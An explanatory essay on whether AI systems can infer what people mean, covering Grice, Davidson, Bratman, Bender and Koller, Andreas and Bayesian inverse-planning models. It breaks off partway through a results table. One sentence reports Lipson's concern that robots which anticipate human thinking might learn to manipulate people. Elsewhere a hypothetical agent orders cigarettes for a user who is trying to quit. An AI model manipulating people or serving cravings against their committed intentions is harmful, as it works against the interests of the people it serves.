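# Can AI Infer What People Mean? Mind-Reading, Intention and the Limits of Detecting Words

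## Words, beliefs and intentions, and why AI developers want machines to infer them

To understand a person, a listener has to recognise the person's words and also work out what the person means, believes, wants and plans to do. People do this all day, mostly without noticing. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers have studied whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do it too, and several AI companies now promise products that would need this ability.

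An example keeps the parts of the problem separate. Nora and Tom are working in the same room, and Tom is sitting by an open window. Nora tells him, "It's cold in here."

### Six levels of one remark

Tom can take in that remark at six levels.

1. The sounds. About a second of more or less continuous noise reaches Tom's ear, without tidy gaps between the words. With a blocked nose or another accent, Nora would have made a different noise.
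2. The words. Tom hears "it's", "cold", "in" and "here" (and not "hear", which sounds the same). A dictation program that prints those four words has made no mistake.
3. The sentence meaning, which is what the words mean by the rules of the language, whoever says them. Here it is that the temperature is low in the place where the speaker is. The rules of English do not settle which room that is, or how low a temperature counts as cold.
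4. The speaker meaning, which is what Nora in particular is trying to get across by using those words on this occasion. She is asking Tom to close the window, though the word "window" never came up.
5. The belief and the desire behind the remark. Nora wants to be warmer. She believes that the cold is coming from the window and that Tom can reach it. She could be wrong: if the draught comes from an air-conditioning vent, Tom can understand her request perfectly, shut the window and leave her as cold as before.
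6. The intention and the wider plan. Nora intends to get the window shut because she plans to stay at that desk until she has finished a report. If she were leaving in five minutes, Tom might do better to lend her his jacket.

Edge's *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions* points out that phones can transcribe most of what their owners dictate, but that this doesn't mean they understand any of it.

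Linguists have catalogued the step from sentence meaning to speaker meaning more thoroughly than any other. The University of Edinburgh's teaching page *Language as action* lists "I'm cold", "Can you close the window?" and "Did you forget the window?" among the many ways of conveying the same message. These are indirect speech acts, in which the speaker takes a form of words conventionally used for one purpose (stating, asking) and uses it for another (requesting). Ruytenbeek's *Indirect Speech Acts* gives "Open the window" as an example of the direct kind. In a direct request, LibreTexts' *Saying, meaning and doing* explains, the speaker means essentially what the sentence means. A machine that had mastered only sentence meaning would cope well with orders but badly with hints. Philosophers use the word implicature for what a speaker conveys without saying and the hearer has to infer. The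 definition of a speech act in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* also leaves room for wordless ones, and Nora could have made her request by rubbing her arms and looking at the window.

The same words can also serve a different intention. A week later, Nora is looking for somewhere to store wine. She steps into a cellar and says to its owner, "It's cold in here." The words and the sentence meaning are the same as before, but now she is pleased, believes the cold will keep her wine in good condition, and intends to rent the place. If the owner went to fetch a heater, he would have misunderstood her intention despite understanding her words.

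A listener can also get the speaker meaning right and the intention wrong. Suppose that Nora, back at her desk, is warm but wants the window shut so that people in the courtyard won't hear the gossip she has for Tom. When she says "It's cold in here", she is still asking him to close the window, and he still understands the request. He is wrong only about her reason. Her words are the same as in the original case, so Tom needs other evidence to tell the two cases apart, such as Nora's bare arms or her habit of gossiping.

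### Belief, desire and intention

The last two levels rest on three terms that people often blur in everyday talk. A belief is a state of taking something to be true, whether or not it is. A desire is a state of wanting something, and it need not lead to a plan to get it. An intention is a commitment to doing something, and it guides the person's further planning and action.

Belief, desire and intention can each occur without the others. A bride may believe that it will rain on her wedding day and want it to stay dry. An insomniac may expect to lie awake tonight without intending to. Someone who has given up smoking can badly want a cigarette while intending not to smoke one. A friend who notices only the desire will offer a cigarette, so this last case matters most for anyone trying to help.

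Commitment distinguishes an intention from other states of mind. A reference page at EPFL, the Swiss technical university, contrasts having a plan to visit the zoo tomorrow with merely admiring one. The content can be the same, but the admirer has not committed to doing anything. Philosophers broadly agree that intentions are closely tied to both desires and beliefs. According to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, an intention motivates a person as a desire does, and most accounts also set some condition on what the person believes, though they differ on which condition.

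Philosophers disagree about whether an intention is anything more than a desire and a belief. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which people fill in as they go along and which shape their later reasoning. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) defends the older view that an intention is simply a desire paired with a belief. If Sinhababu is right, a system that has correctly identified the relevant desire and belief has no further mental state to find. On Bratman's view, it must also find out what the person has settled on doing and how that fits with their other plans. The smoker's case shows at least that a list of someone's desires is not enough to identify their intention.

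### Common ground and two kinds of mind-reading

Nora can hint because she and Tom share a situation. Both can feel the draught and see the window, and each knows that the other can. Common ground is what a speaker and hearer both take for granted and know that they share. Geurts (2024), in an entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines a woman called Betty who emails Fred to say that she will be in town tomorrow and then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men now have the same information, but it isn't common ground between them because neither knows that the other has it. It would have been if she had written to them jointly.

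The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Common Ground* defines the condition exactly, using the example of two people, Ken and Maggy, who have agreed to meet at the British Museum at noon. Besides expecting to be there, each must believe a statement that the entry labels x: that both of them believe (a) that they each expect to meet at the museum at noon, and (b) that x itself is true. Because x refers to itself, it covers Ken's belief, Maggy's belief about Ken's belief, Ken's belief about that, and so on without end. Nobody has to think through the whole series, but if one of the early beliefs is missing, the hint fails. For example, if Nora can see that the window is open and Tom, behind a curtain, cannot, he may take her remark for small talk.

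Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the broader capacity to attribute mental states to others and use them to predict behaviour. The term goes back to a 1978 paper in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. The word "theory" is apt because nobody can observe another person's beliefs directly, so people have to infer them from behaviour. A common test of this ability is the false-belief test, in which the person being tested has to say what someone else will think or do when that person's belief differs from the facts.

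"Mind-reading" is the informal word for the same skill, but it also has a second, separate sense. *Have AI Chatbots Developed Theory of Mind?* (Whang, 2023) describes the everyday kind, in which people take in faces, movements and words and then decide or intuit what might be going on in someone's head. The other kind uses a brain decoder, a system that turns recordings of the brain into words, images or commands. Decoding brain recordings does not necessarily reveal more about what someone means. If a decoder recovered Nora's silent thought "It's cold in here", somebody would still have to work out whether she was thinking of the window or the wine. From here on, mind-reading means the everyday skill unless brain recordings are involved.

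Most AI systems that now try to infer what people mean are language models. Developers train these models to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, including web pages, books and text messages, and then usually train them further to follow instructions. The training text for a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT may include many examples of people hinting that they want a window closed, but when a user types "It's cold in here", the message contains no information about the draught.

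### What developers have said they want

Engineers wanted machines to infer what people want well before chatbots were any good, because programmers who try to list every goal and preference a machine should balance always leave some out. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) gives the example of the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh, who had often got stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind, because its programmers had told it to avoid moving objects. The computer scientist Stuart Russell is the best-known advocate of a different design, in which the machine is meant to serve human preferences but starts out uncertain what they are. According to BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, people's actions then give the machine information about what they want.

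Other researchers describe the aim as understanding minds. In *DeepMind AI is learning to understand the 'thoughts' of others* (Revell, 2018), Neil Rabinowitz of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said that the more machines learn to understand others, "the better they can interpret requests". Hod Lipson, who builds robots at Columbia University, argued in the New Scientist article *The socially savvy AIs that seem to possess theory of mind* (2023) that if robots and AI are to fit smoothly into people's lives, their makers must give them "this gift that evolution has given us to read other people's minds".

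By then, an experiment from Lipson's own laboratory had already been described in terms that went beyond what it tested. In *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind*, Chen, Vondrick and Lipson (2021) programmed a small robot to drive towards green circles, in one condition only when no obstacle blocked its line of sight. A second system saw the scene through an overhead camera and had to produce a picture of where the robot would go. It succeeded 98.5% of the time across four kinds of behaviour. The university's announcement, *Robot Displays a Glimmer of Empathy to a Partner Robot* (Evarts, 2021), said the system had learned to predict its partner's "future actions and goals". The paper is more careful and states that it does not ask whether the observer can identify the robot's goal, partly because a goal is a hidden variable that may not exist and is open to interpretation.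 It compares the prediction to watching a colleague get up with an empty cup and expecting to see her back at her desk with a full one. An observer could expect this by working out that she wants coffee, or just by having seen it happen every morning, so a correct prediction does not show which method the observer used. Lipson also acknowledged, in Evarts's account, that robots able to anticipate how humans think might learn to manipulate them.

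By 2026 companies had made this aim part of their plans. Simo, in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, wrote that OpenAI planned that year to turn ChatGPT into a "super-assistant" that will "understand your goals, remember context over time" and help without waiting for a request. In June another OpenAI executive, Thibault Sottiaux, told Fortune (2026) that the company wanted an assistant that remembers what users care about and improves as it learns more about them. In July Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, predicted that billions of people would have a personal AI agent within five years (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says billions will have a personal AI agent*). An agent here is an AI system that acts for its user, for instance by ordering groceries, as well as answering questions. In his essay of 10 August, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*,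 Zuckerberg promises everyone an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about".

Neither company defines "understand" or "goals", and much of what they describe requires less than those words suggest. Zuckerberg's daughter loves to bake, so his agent plans recipes for the weekend and orders the ingredients. That is useful, but once someone has told the agent about the baking, it requires memory and a shopping account more than any inference about a mind. In an interview, *OpenAI's Fidji Simo Plans to Make ChatGPT Way More Useful*, Simo gave the harder case of users who write that they feel on top of the world and have not slept in two days. The words seem fine, she said, but a clinical psychologist would recognise mania. OpenAI works with psychologists to detect the difference, and she conceded that a false alarm is "really annoying" for somebody who is merely happy.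 Judgements about mania can be checked against a clinician's, and both missed cases and false alarms can be counted, but OpenAI's plan offers no comparable standard for "your goals".

Meta comes closer to proposing a test. Its essay defines alignment, the field's word for getting AI systems to pursue what people want of them, as "helping each person achieve their goals, not ours". Zuckerberg argues that people will not hand sensitive tasks to agents they distrust, and that they will distrust agents that work against their interests. He concludes that if billions of people come to use and scrutinise such agents, the companies will have solved alignment with individuals' interests. Users do notice when an agent orders the wrong flour, and many would drop one that kept doing it. But wide use shows only that people find a product worth having. The argument is weakest when a person desires something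 he intends to avoid. Suppose an agent notices that its owner, who is trying to quit smoking, craves cigarettes, and has a packet delivered on a bad evening. It has served one of his goals, in the loose sense of the word, but defeated the one he had committed himself to, and he may well go on using it.

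## Philosophical arguments about finding a speaker's intention in text

Since the 1950s, philosophers of language have asked what it is for someone to mean something by their words, and what evidence a listener has of that meaning. These questions are part of what OpenAI and Meta leave undefined. Most of the philosophers were thinking only of people, but the researchers who now disagree about language models still argue largely in the philosophers' terms.

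### Grice's three clauses

The best-known definition of speaker meaning comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) first sets aside another use of the word "mean". If a child's spots mean measles, the child has measles, and nobody meant anything by the spots. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, but the conductor who rang them may have miscounted. The conductor meant something by the rings, and Grice wanted to define this kind of meaning. His definition has three clauses, and he added each one to exclude a case that the definition had allowed without it.

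The first clause is that the speaker intends to produce some effect in an audience, such as a belief. This is not enough, because a man who leaves someone else's handkerchief at a murder scene intends the detective to form a belief about the culprit, but he has not told the detective anything.

So Grice adds that the speaker must intend the audience to recognise this intention. The murderer fails that condition, since he needs his intention to stay hidden. Herod meets it when he presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, because he wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this. But he has shown her that John is dead rather than told her, since the head would have convinced her whatever she made of his intentions.

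The third clause is that recognition of the speaker's intention must help to produce the effect. Grice compares showing Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mr X's wife and showing him a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would have alarmed Mr X even if he had found it by accident, but the drawing will alarm him only if he thinks that whoever drew it is trying to inform him and isn't just doodling. Grice says the speaker intends to induce a belief "by means of the recognition of this intention". Requests work the same way, except that the intended effect is an action.

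Nora's "It's cold in here" meets all three conditions. She intends Tom to close the window, to see that she wants him to, and to close it partly because he sees this. If she had secretly turned down the heating until he shut the window for his own comfort, she would have got the same result without meaning anything.

Grice also counts only a speaker's primary intention as part of the meaning, so Nora's wish to keep people in the courtyard from hearing her gossip is not part of what she meant. A system could therefore work out everything a user means and still miss the goals that OpenAI and Meta say their products will understand.

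Grice thought people judge a speaker's intentions much as they judge the intentions behind any action. They assume a phrase is being used in its normal way unless they have good reason not to, and when in doubt they look at what the speaker is obviously trying to do. For example, if a man at a fire shouts for a "pump", they assume he wants one for fighting the fire, not a bicycle pump.

The definition has critics, including Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, who founded the main rival theory. In *Beyond Speaker's Meaning* (2015), they discuss difficulties with the three clauses and argue that a theory of communication has to cover a much wider range of acts than Grice was concerned with.

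### Working out an implicature

Grice's second contribution concerns how a listener gets from the words to the meaning when the two differ. Neale, in *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*, credits him with separating what a sentence means, what a speaker said by uttering it and what the speaker meant. Someone who hears "He is in the grip of a vice" and knows English but not the context can't tell who "he" is, or whether "vice" means a bad habit or a workshop tool. A listener has to settle both to know what the speaker said, before working out anything the speaker hinted at.

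For the last step, Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, proposes a cooperative principle, under which people in a conversation expect each other to contribute what its accepted purpose requires at that point. He spells this out in four groups of maxims. Speakers should give as much information as is needed (Quantity), not say what they believe is false or lack evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (Manner). Implicatures often arise when a speaker plainly breaks a maxim and the listener assumes the speaker is still cooperating.

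Grice's best example is a professor's reference letter for a pupil, Mr X, who has applied for a job in philosophy. The letter says only that Mr X's command of English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly. The reader can reason as follows.

1. The professor has given far less information than a reference requires.
2. He isn't refusing to cooperate, because then he need not have written at all.
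3. He isn't short of information either. Mr X is his pupil, and he knows that the reader wants to hear more than this.
4. So he must want to convey something that he is reluctant to write down.
5. That makes sense only if he thinks Mr X is no good at philosophy.

Grice lists what this reasoning requires: the ordinary meaning of the words, the maxims, the context, background knowledge, and the fact that both parties have all of this and know or assume that they do. The letter itself supplies only the first. The same two sentences would be a decent reference if sent to a hotel that wanted a punctual receptionist with good English. A language model trained on thousands of references may well have learned their usual conventions, but someone still has to give it information about the job.

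Grice wrote that readers can grasp an implicature intuitively, without consciously going through these steps, provided that an argument could replace the intuition. So when a person or a machine says that the professor thinks poorly of Mr X, the answer doesn't show whether they reasoned about the professor. They may simply have learned that short references are bad ones.

### Decoding and inferring

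Before Grice, the standard account of communication was what Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, call the code model, in which a communicator encodes a message into a signal and the audience decodes it with an identical copy of the code. In the inferential model, which they credit to Grice and develop themselves, the communicator provides evidence of what she intends to convey and the audience infers it from that evidence.

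The two models differ most over how communication can fail. If communication were only coding, a clear signal and a shared code would guarantee success. On the inferential view, Tom can receive every word, know English perfectly and still wrongly conclude that Nora is making small talk. Decoding still matters on this view because the sentence's meaning is one of the clues to what the speaker intends. Wilson and Sperber also replace Grice's principle and maxims with a single expectation, that what a speaker deliberately communicates will be relevant enough to be worth the listener's attention.

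In *Pragmatics, Modularity and Mind-reading*, Sperber and Wilson suggest that people understand speech with a dedicated mechanism, which has its own principles and evolved as a specialisation of a more general ability to read minds. If so, understanding hints and tracking beliefs are partly separate skills even in people, and researchers would have little reason to assume that a machine that does well at one will do well at the other.

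### Belief and meaning have to be worked out together

A listener who infers a speaker's meaning uses what she knows of the speaker's beliefs. The American philosopher Donald Davidson saw a difficulty in this, because her evidence about those beliefs is largely what the speaker says.

Suppose a visitor looks at a rook on the lawn and says, "There's a crow." If she uses "crow" as ornithologists do, her belief is false. If she can tell rooks from crows, she must be using "crow" for any large black bird, and her belief is true. The remark fits both explanations. A listener who knew what she meant could work out what she believed, and vice versa, but the listener starts out knowing neither.

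Davidson's solution was to work out the speaker's beliefs and meanings together. He started with the hardest case, which he called radical interpretation, where the interpreter knows nothing of the speaker's language. He thought the interpreter could still observe that the speaker holds certain sentences true in certain circumstances. The interpreter must then assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly consistent with one another and mostly true by the interpreter's own standards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* calls these two principles of charity coherence and correspondence. Holding the beliefs roughly fixed, the interpreter can propose meanings for the sentences, then go back and mark particular beliefs as mistaken where that makes better sense of the whole. The same entry stresses that Davidson also had ordinary encounters in mind, even those in a supermarket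 queue.

*Meaning, Truth and Interpretation*, a paper on Davidson's programme, argues that the radical interpreter cannot reach his goal with the limited data he has.

A chatbot has an advantage over Davidson's interpreter because its training text shows how millions of people use the word "crow". It can check whether a user's statements are consistent, but unlike the interpreter, it can't look at the lawn when the user types that there is a crow on it. If a user writes that the meeting is on Thursday and the calendar has it on Wednesday, the sentence alone doesn't show whether the user has the day wrong or means a different meeting.

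### When the speaker has not decided

All these accounts assume there is an intention to find. Michael Bratman's view of intentions as parts of partial plans gives a reason to doubt that there always is one. He thinks it is sensible to leave details for later, since people have limited time to think and do not know what will come up.

Nora tells Tom on Tuesday that she will bring something to his party on Saturday. She really intends to, so she will turn down other invitations for that evening and will have to go to a shop at some point. But she hasn't decided between wine and a cake. If Tom tries to work out which of them she meant by "something", he is looking for a fact that does not exist yet. A friend who knows her habits might correctly predict that she will bring wine, but he would still be wrong if he said on Tuesday that she intended to bring wine.

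Even if Nora would have said "wine" had Tom asked, that doesn't show she intended wine all along, because a tendency to choose something when asked is weaker than a commitment to it. Her answer might have depended on the question. If he had asked whether she could do dessert, she might just as readily have chosen the cake.

Grice accepted that what a speaker means can be unsettled. Most speakers can report what they meant when asked afterwards, but Grice observed that a philosopher asked to explain an unclear passage in his own work gives an answer that is "more like a decision" than a memory. He also allowed that an implicature may have no single content. In another of his examples, a man says of a friend with a new job at a bank that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The man could be hinting that the friend is easily tempted, or that the colleagues are treacherous.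 Grice concluded that when the list of possible explanations for a remark is open, what the speaker implied is indeterminate too.

When a speaker has left something open, an AI that says so is correct, but a test with one right answer per question cannot reward it. The same problem arises in practice when people delegate a task to an AI agent and change their aims along the way.

### The octopus

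In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) use the distinction between words and intentions to argue that language models understand nothing. They call the observable side of language its form, which includes marks on a page, bytes, and movements of the mouth or hands. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people can use them to evoke. These intents are about things outside language, such as windows and bank accounts. On their account, understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. They define a language model strictly as a system trained only to predict strings, so it receives expressions without the intents. They conclude that it cannot learn the relation between the two, however much text it gets.

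They conclude that such a system misses hints and also cannot learn sentence meaning, because sentence meaning too links words to something beyond words.

The argument is best known for a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns. It eventually learns to predict how B will answer A, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

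The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to answer similar messages that way. A is satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear attacks A and she begs for advice on making a weapon out of sticks. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are, and has nothing useful to say. Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, a language model of the time, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!"

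That part of the argument has held up poorly, because a current chatbot answers the same plea with sensible advice. Bender and Koller also held that a system without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies to keep up the pretence. Later models can handle requests that nobody had written before, which counts against this. But Bender and Koller's central claim is about what text contains, and a good answer about bears does not directly refute it. In slides for a talk, Bender (2024) still maintained that a language model captures how word forms are distributed in text, and that this is nothing like understanding.

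Critics have attacked two of the premises, one of which is that the training data contain only form. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruno and Hupkes, 2024) notes that several researchers think the training signal of at least some models goes beyond form. Bender and Koller had already conceded part of this. They wrote that a collection of program code includes tests that pair inputs with correct outputs, and that a learner equipped to recognise those tests would have more than form to learn from. They also exempt systems trained on text together with pictures or records of successful interactions. Most chatbots on sale in 2026 have had further training on human judgements of their answers, and many have learned from images, so the strict argument applies to few of them as whole systems.

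The other disputed premise is that meaning must connect words to something outside language. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, describes the philosopher Reto Gubelmann's alternative, that the meaning of an utterance rests on a community's norms for using it. On this view, those norms leave traces in the training text, and a model can in principle learn them. Bender and Koller would reply that people use language to act on one another in the world, and that a record of the words leaves most of this out. They point to studies in which children learn words when they and another person are attending to the same thing, but pick up little from television.

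### Andreas's incoherent encyclopedia

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, starts from the same facts about training and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), he argues that models predicting the next word sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and of the people it mentions. He also argues that these representations affect what the model writes next, much as an author's state of mind affects what the author writes.

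His argument needs three premises. Each document mostly comes from someone with fairly coherent beliefs and aims, even though the internet as a whole contradicts itself. Knowing those beliefs and aims helps to predict how the document continues. And training on prediction is effective enough to discover this without being told. Andreas puts the process that generates text as a chain, in which beliefs B and desires D lead to a communicative intention I, and the intention leads to an utterance U:

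p(U) = Σ p(B, D) · p(I | B, D) · p(U | I)

The sum runs over every combination of belief, desire and intention. A model is trained only on the utterances, so it has to infer anything it learns about the beliefs, desires and intentions behind them.

To show that this can happen, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-types believe one list of statements, B-types believe a different list, and O-types believe everything on both lists, even statements that contradict each other. Each article consists of ten statements that its one author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles without labeling their authors. A simple classifier could identify the type of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state at the fifth position. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of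 the time.

If the lists are equally long and do not overlap, and each position holds one statement drawn at random, 98% is about the best accuracy possible. An ideal reader who sees five statements from list A will guess an A-type author, and one who sees a mixture will know that the author is an O-type. The guess fails only when an O-type happens to draw all five statements from one list, which has a probability of 1 in 16. O-types write a third of the articles, so the ideal reader is wrong once in 48 articles, or right about 98% of the time. On these assumptions, the network's state held practically all the information in the text about the author's type, and the remaining errors occur because an O-type has written exactly what an A-type would have written.

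Andreas also gives examples from full-sized models. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 was told that Pat is a physicist, it continued the story with Pat predicting that a bowling ball and a leaf would fall at the same rate in a vacuum. When told that Pat had never seen the demonstration, it had Pat expect the bowling ball to land first, and added that this was wrong. Andreas also reports an experiment in which researchers asked models questions that people on the internet often get wrong. About 38% of the answers were truthful under an ordinary prompt, compared with 58% when the prompt attributed them to a careful Professor Smith and less than 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. The models could evidently adjust to the kind of author they were continuing, though Andreas stresses how often they failed. He concluded from these results, which date from 2022 and earlier, that the models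 captured belief and intention only in narrow cases and had no general ability to do so. Later researchers have looked for evidence of this ability inside newer models.

### What each side denies

Bender and Koller could accept the encyclopedia experiment and deny that it involves belief. They could argue that the network has learned which statements appear together but has never connected "cats are mammals" to a cat, and that readers call its internal state a representation of belief because Andreas presented the text as the work of imagined authors. Andreas can accept most of this. He claims only that models represent agents in a narrow sense, and he says that his network as a whole has no coherent beliefs.

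Bender and Koller disagree with Andreas about whether text alone carries information about people's intentions, without any independent record of them. Bender and Koller call it hopeless to reconstruct intentions from linguistic form alone. Andreas has the stronger argument, at least for broad features such as which camp a writer belongs to, because writers with different beliefs write differently and a good predictor can use those differences.

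It is harder to infer what an individual speaker intends. According to Andreas, a model infers an agent *likely* to have produced the text. If most people who say that it's cold want to be warmer, a model will usually be right to infer that Nora does too. It will be wrong when she wants to gossip, for the same reason that the ideal reader mistakes some O-types for A-types. More text from other people would not help, though more evidence about Nora might. The chain also starts every utterance from an existing intention, and Bratman's partial plans cast doubt on that. Andreas acknowledges in a footnote that some real text has no particular communicative intention behind it.

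### Does an interpreter need a mind?

John Searle, another American philosopher, gave the classic reason for thinking so in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following rules in books. To people outside, the answers seem to come from someone who understands Chinese, but the man does not. In a passage that Gvoždiak quotes, Searle wrote that he understood English because he was "a certain sort of organism" with a certain biological structure.

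Gvoždiak treats the octopus as a newer version of Searle's thought experiment. But Searle assumes the answers are perfect, while Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form would eventually give answers that reveal its lack of understanding. If Searle is right, a machine could correctly infer every time that Nora wants the window shut and still understand nothing. That would be an important fact about the machine, but it wouldn't make the inference less useful to Nora.

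Daniel Dennett, Searle's long-standing opponent, thought that anything has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. Taking this stance means treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. A person playing a chess computer does this when she assumes that it wants to protect its queen. For Dennett, there is no deeper fact about whether the computer has beliefs. On this view, a machine that reliably tracked what people believe and want would be interpreting them, whatever it was made of.

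Andreas uses a similar standard and cites Dennett for comparison. Roughly, he counts part of a system's state as a belief if it carries a lot of information about what the system has observed, and as a desire if it is independent of those observations but informative about the system's actions. He says a language model can have beliefs by this standard, in the same sense that a robot's navigation system does. Many people would see that as a reason to use a stricter standard.

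In *Going Whole Hog*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) go much further than Andreas and defend the view that chatbots have full cognitive lives. Two of their opening points are useful even to readers who reject that conclusion. First, showing that a model completes text does not show that it *only* completes text, just as a van Gogh is pigment in oil but not only that. Second, bizarre mistakes do not prove that a mind is absent, since small children make plenty of them. The mistakes still matter to someone deciding whether to rely on a machine's reading of her, but that is a different question from whether the machine has a mind.

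Grice wasn't writing about machines, but his definition of meaning sets conditions on the speaker. A user who types a hint to a chatbot, thinking there is some chance that it will catch on, can satisfy them even if the chatbot has no mind. The user then means something, which the chatbot can get right or wrong. However, Grice also required that recognising the intention give the audience a reason to respond, and not merely trigger a response. If a man blushes automatically whenever he recognises a particular grunt as a signal to blush, the grunt has no meaning of this kind. This requirement is difficult to apply to chatbots, because Searle and Dennett would disagree about whether anything is ever a reason for one. Gvoždiak looks beyond Grice because of such human-specific assumptions, and prefers probabilistic accounts of conversation such as the rational speech act model.

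### Which disputes experiments could settle

No test of a machine's answers could refute Searle's argument, because he granted from the start that the answers could be as good as a person's. Bender and Koller's conclusion can be partly tested. They considered that translation systems trained on separate text in each language might one day match those trained on paired translations. They admitted that this would seem to contradict them, but said they would take it to show that accurate translation does not require understanding. That reply protects their definition of meaning but makes it less informative about what machines can do. Their prediction that a system trained only on form will fail a sensitive enough test can be tested, but doing so properly would require a model that had learned from nothing but text, and few commercial chatbots qualify.

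Experiments are more useful for testing the other claims. Researchers can check Andreas's second claim by altering a model's internal representation of an author and seeing whether the text changes to match. They can separate belief from meaning, as Davidson's problem requires, by keeping a speaker's words fixed and varying what the speaker has had a chance to see. They can compare machines' scores on understanding hints with their scores on inferring beliefs to see whether a machine can have one skill without the other. Before marking a machine's guess about someone's intention as wrong, they can ask the person more than once, in different words, to see whether the person had a settled intention.

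## Mathematical models that infer goals from actions and words

Psychologists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of parts of mind-reading, and they can compare the models' results with what people conclude from the same evidence. The early models dealt with how people move, and later ones deal with what people say. To write such a model, researchers have to state what an observer must assume about people. An observer can't learn at least one of these assumptions by watching people, no matter how long they watch.

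### Inverse planning

Planning runs from mental states to actions. A woman who wants tea and believes it is in the left jar opens the left jar. Inverse planning runs the other way: an observer sees the action, considers each combination of goal and belief the person might have, and asks how likely each one would have made that action. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the arithmetic:

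P(goal, belief | action) ∝ P(action | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

The last term is the prior, the probability the observer gave that combination of goal and belief beforehand. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal and belief would act this way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two terms for each combination and then scales the results to add up to 1.

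Suppose Tom sees Nora open the left of two unlabelled jars. Beforehand, he thought there was a 0.6 probability that she wanted tea and believed it was in that jar, and a 0.4 probability that she wanted coffee and believed it was there. Both combinations predict equally well that she will open the left jar, so the likelihoods cancel out. Tom's probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4, and he learns nothing from her action about which drink she wants.

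Then Nora says that she needs to wake up. Tom estimates that someone who wants coffee would say this with probability 0.5 and someone who wants tea with probability 0.1. Tea now scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and coffee scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so the probability that Nora wants coffee is 0.20 / 0.26, or about 0.77.

The answer depends heavily on the likelihoods, which are Tom's assumptions about Nora. If Nora drinks strong tea in the mornings, the probability that she would say the same thing when she wants tea might be 0.4. The probability that she wants coffee is then only 0.45. Tom can use Bayes' rule to combine his assumptions, but not to check whether they are right.

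### The food trucks

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested whether people's inferences follow this arithmetic. Participants watched a triangle, which stood for a hungry student, move around a simple map with two parking spots for food trucks. The trucks could be Korean, Lebanese or Mexican.

In one scenario, the student can see from his office that the Korean truck is in the near spot, but a building blocks his view of the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, then turns back and goes to the Korean truck. Participants concluded that he liked Mexican food best and Korean second, and that he had probably believed the Mexican truck was in the far spot. The Mexican truck was in neither spot that day, so an observer who assumed that people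 want whatever they walk towards could not have reached this answer.

The model of Baker and colleagues reaches it by multiplying four probabilities:

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

Reading from the right, the student starts with some belief B₀ and desires D in a situation S. His percept P is whatever is in his line of sight. He uses it to update his belief to B₁, then chooses an action A that suits the new belief and his desires. Each step takes a little effort, so he won't walk around a building without a reason. He usually takes the best action available but sometimes takes a worse one, and the researchers chose the rate of these mistakes that best fitted their participants' answers.

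Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and his initial belief in 73 scenarios. When Baker and colleagues averaged the results within seven types of scenario, the model's predictions correlated with the participants' ratings at 0.97 for desires and 0.91 for beliefs (1 is a perfect straight-line match). Across the individual scenarios, the correlations were 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs.

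In a second experiment, participants had to work out from the student's path which food cart was where. They knew that he preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. In one case he looks at the cart to the north, walks on until he can see the one to the west, and returns north. He must be hoping for something better than the northern cart, so that one isn't Afghan. He stops searching once he sees the western cart, which makes sense if it is the Afghan one and is closed. So the Burmese cart is in the north and the Colombian cart, which he never looks at, is in the east. This was the favoured answer both among participants and in the model.

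Baker and colleagues also removed parts of the model to see what each contributed, and built a rival model that used only motion cues, such as whether the student was moving towards a truck. These were the correlations with people's judgements:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
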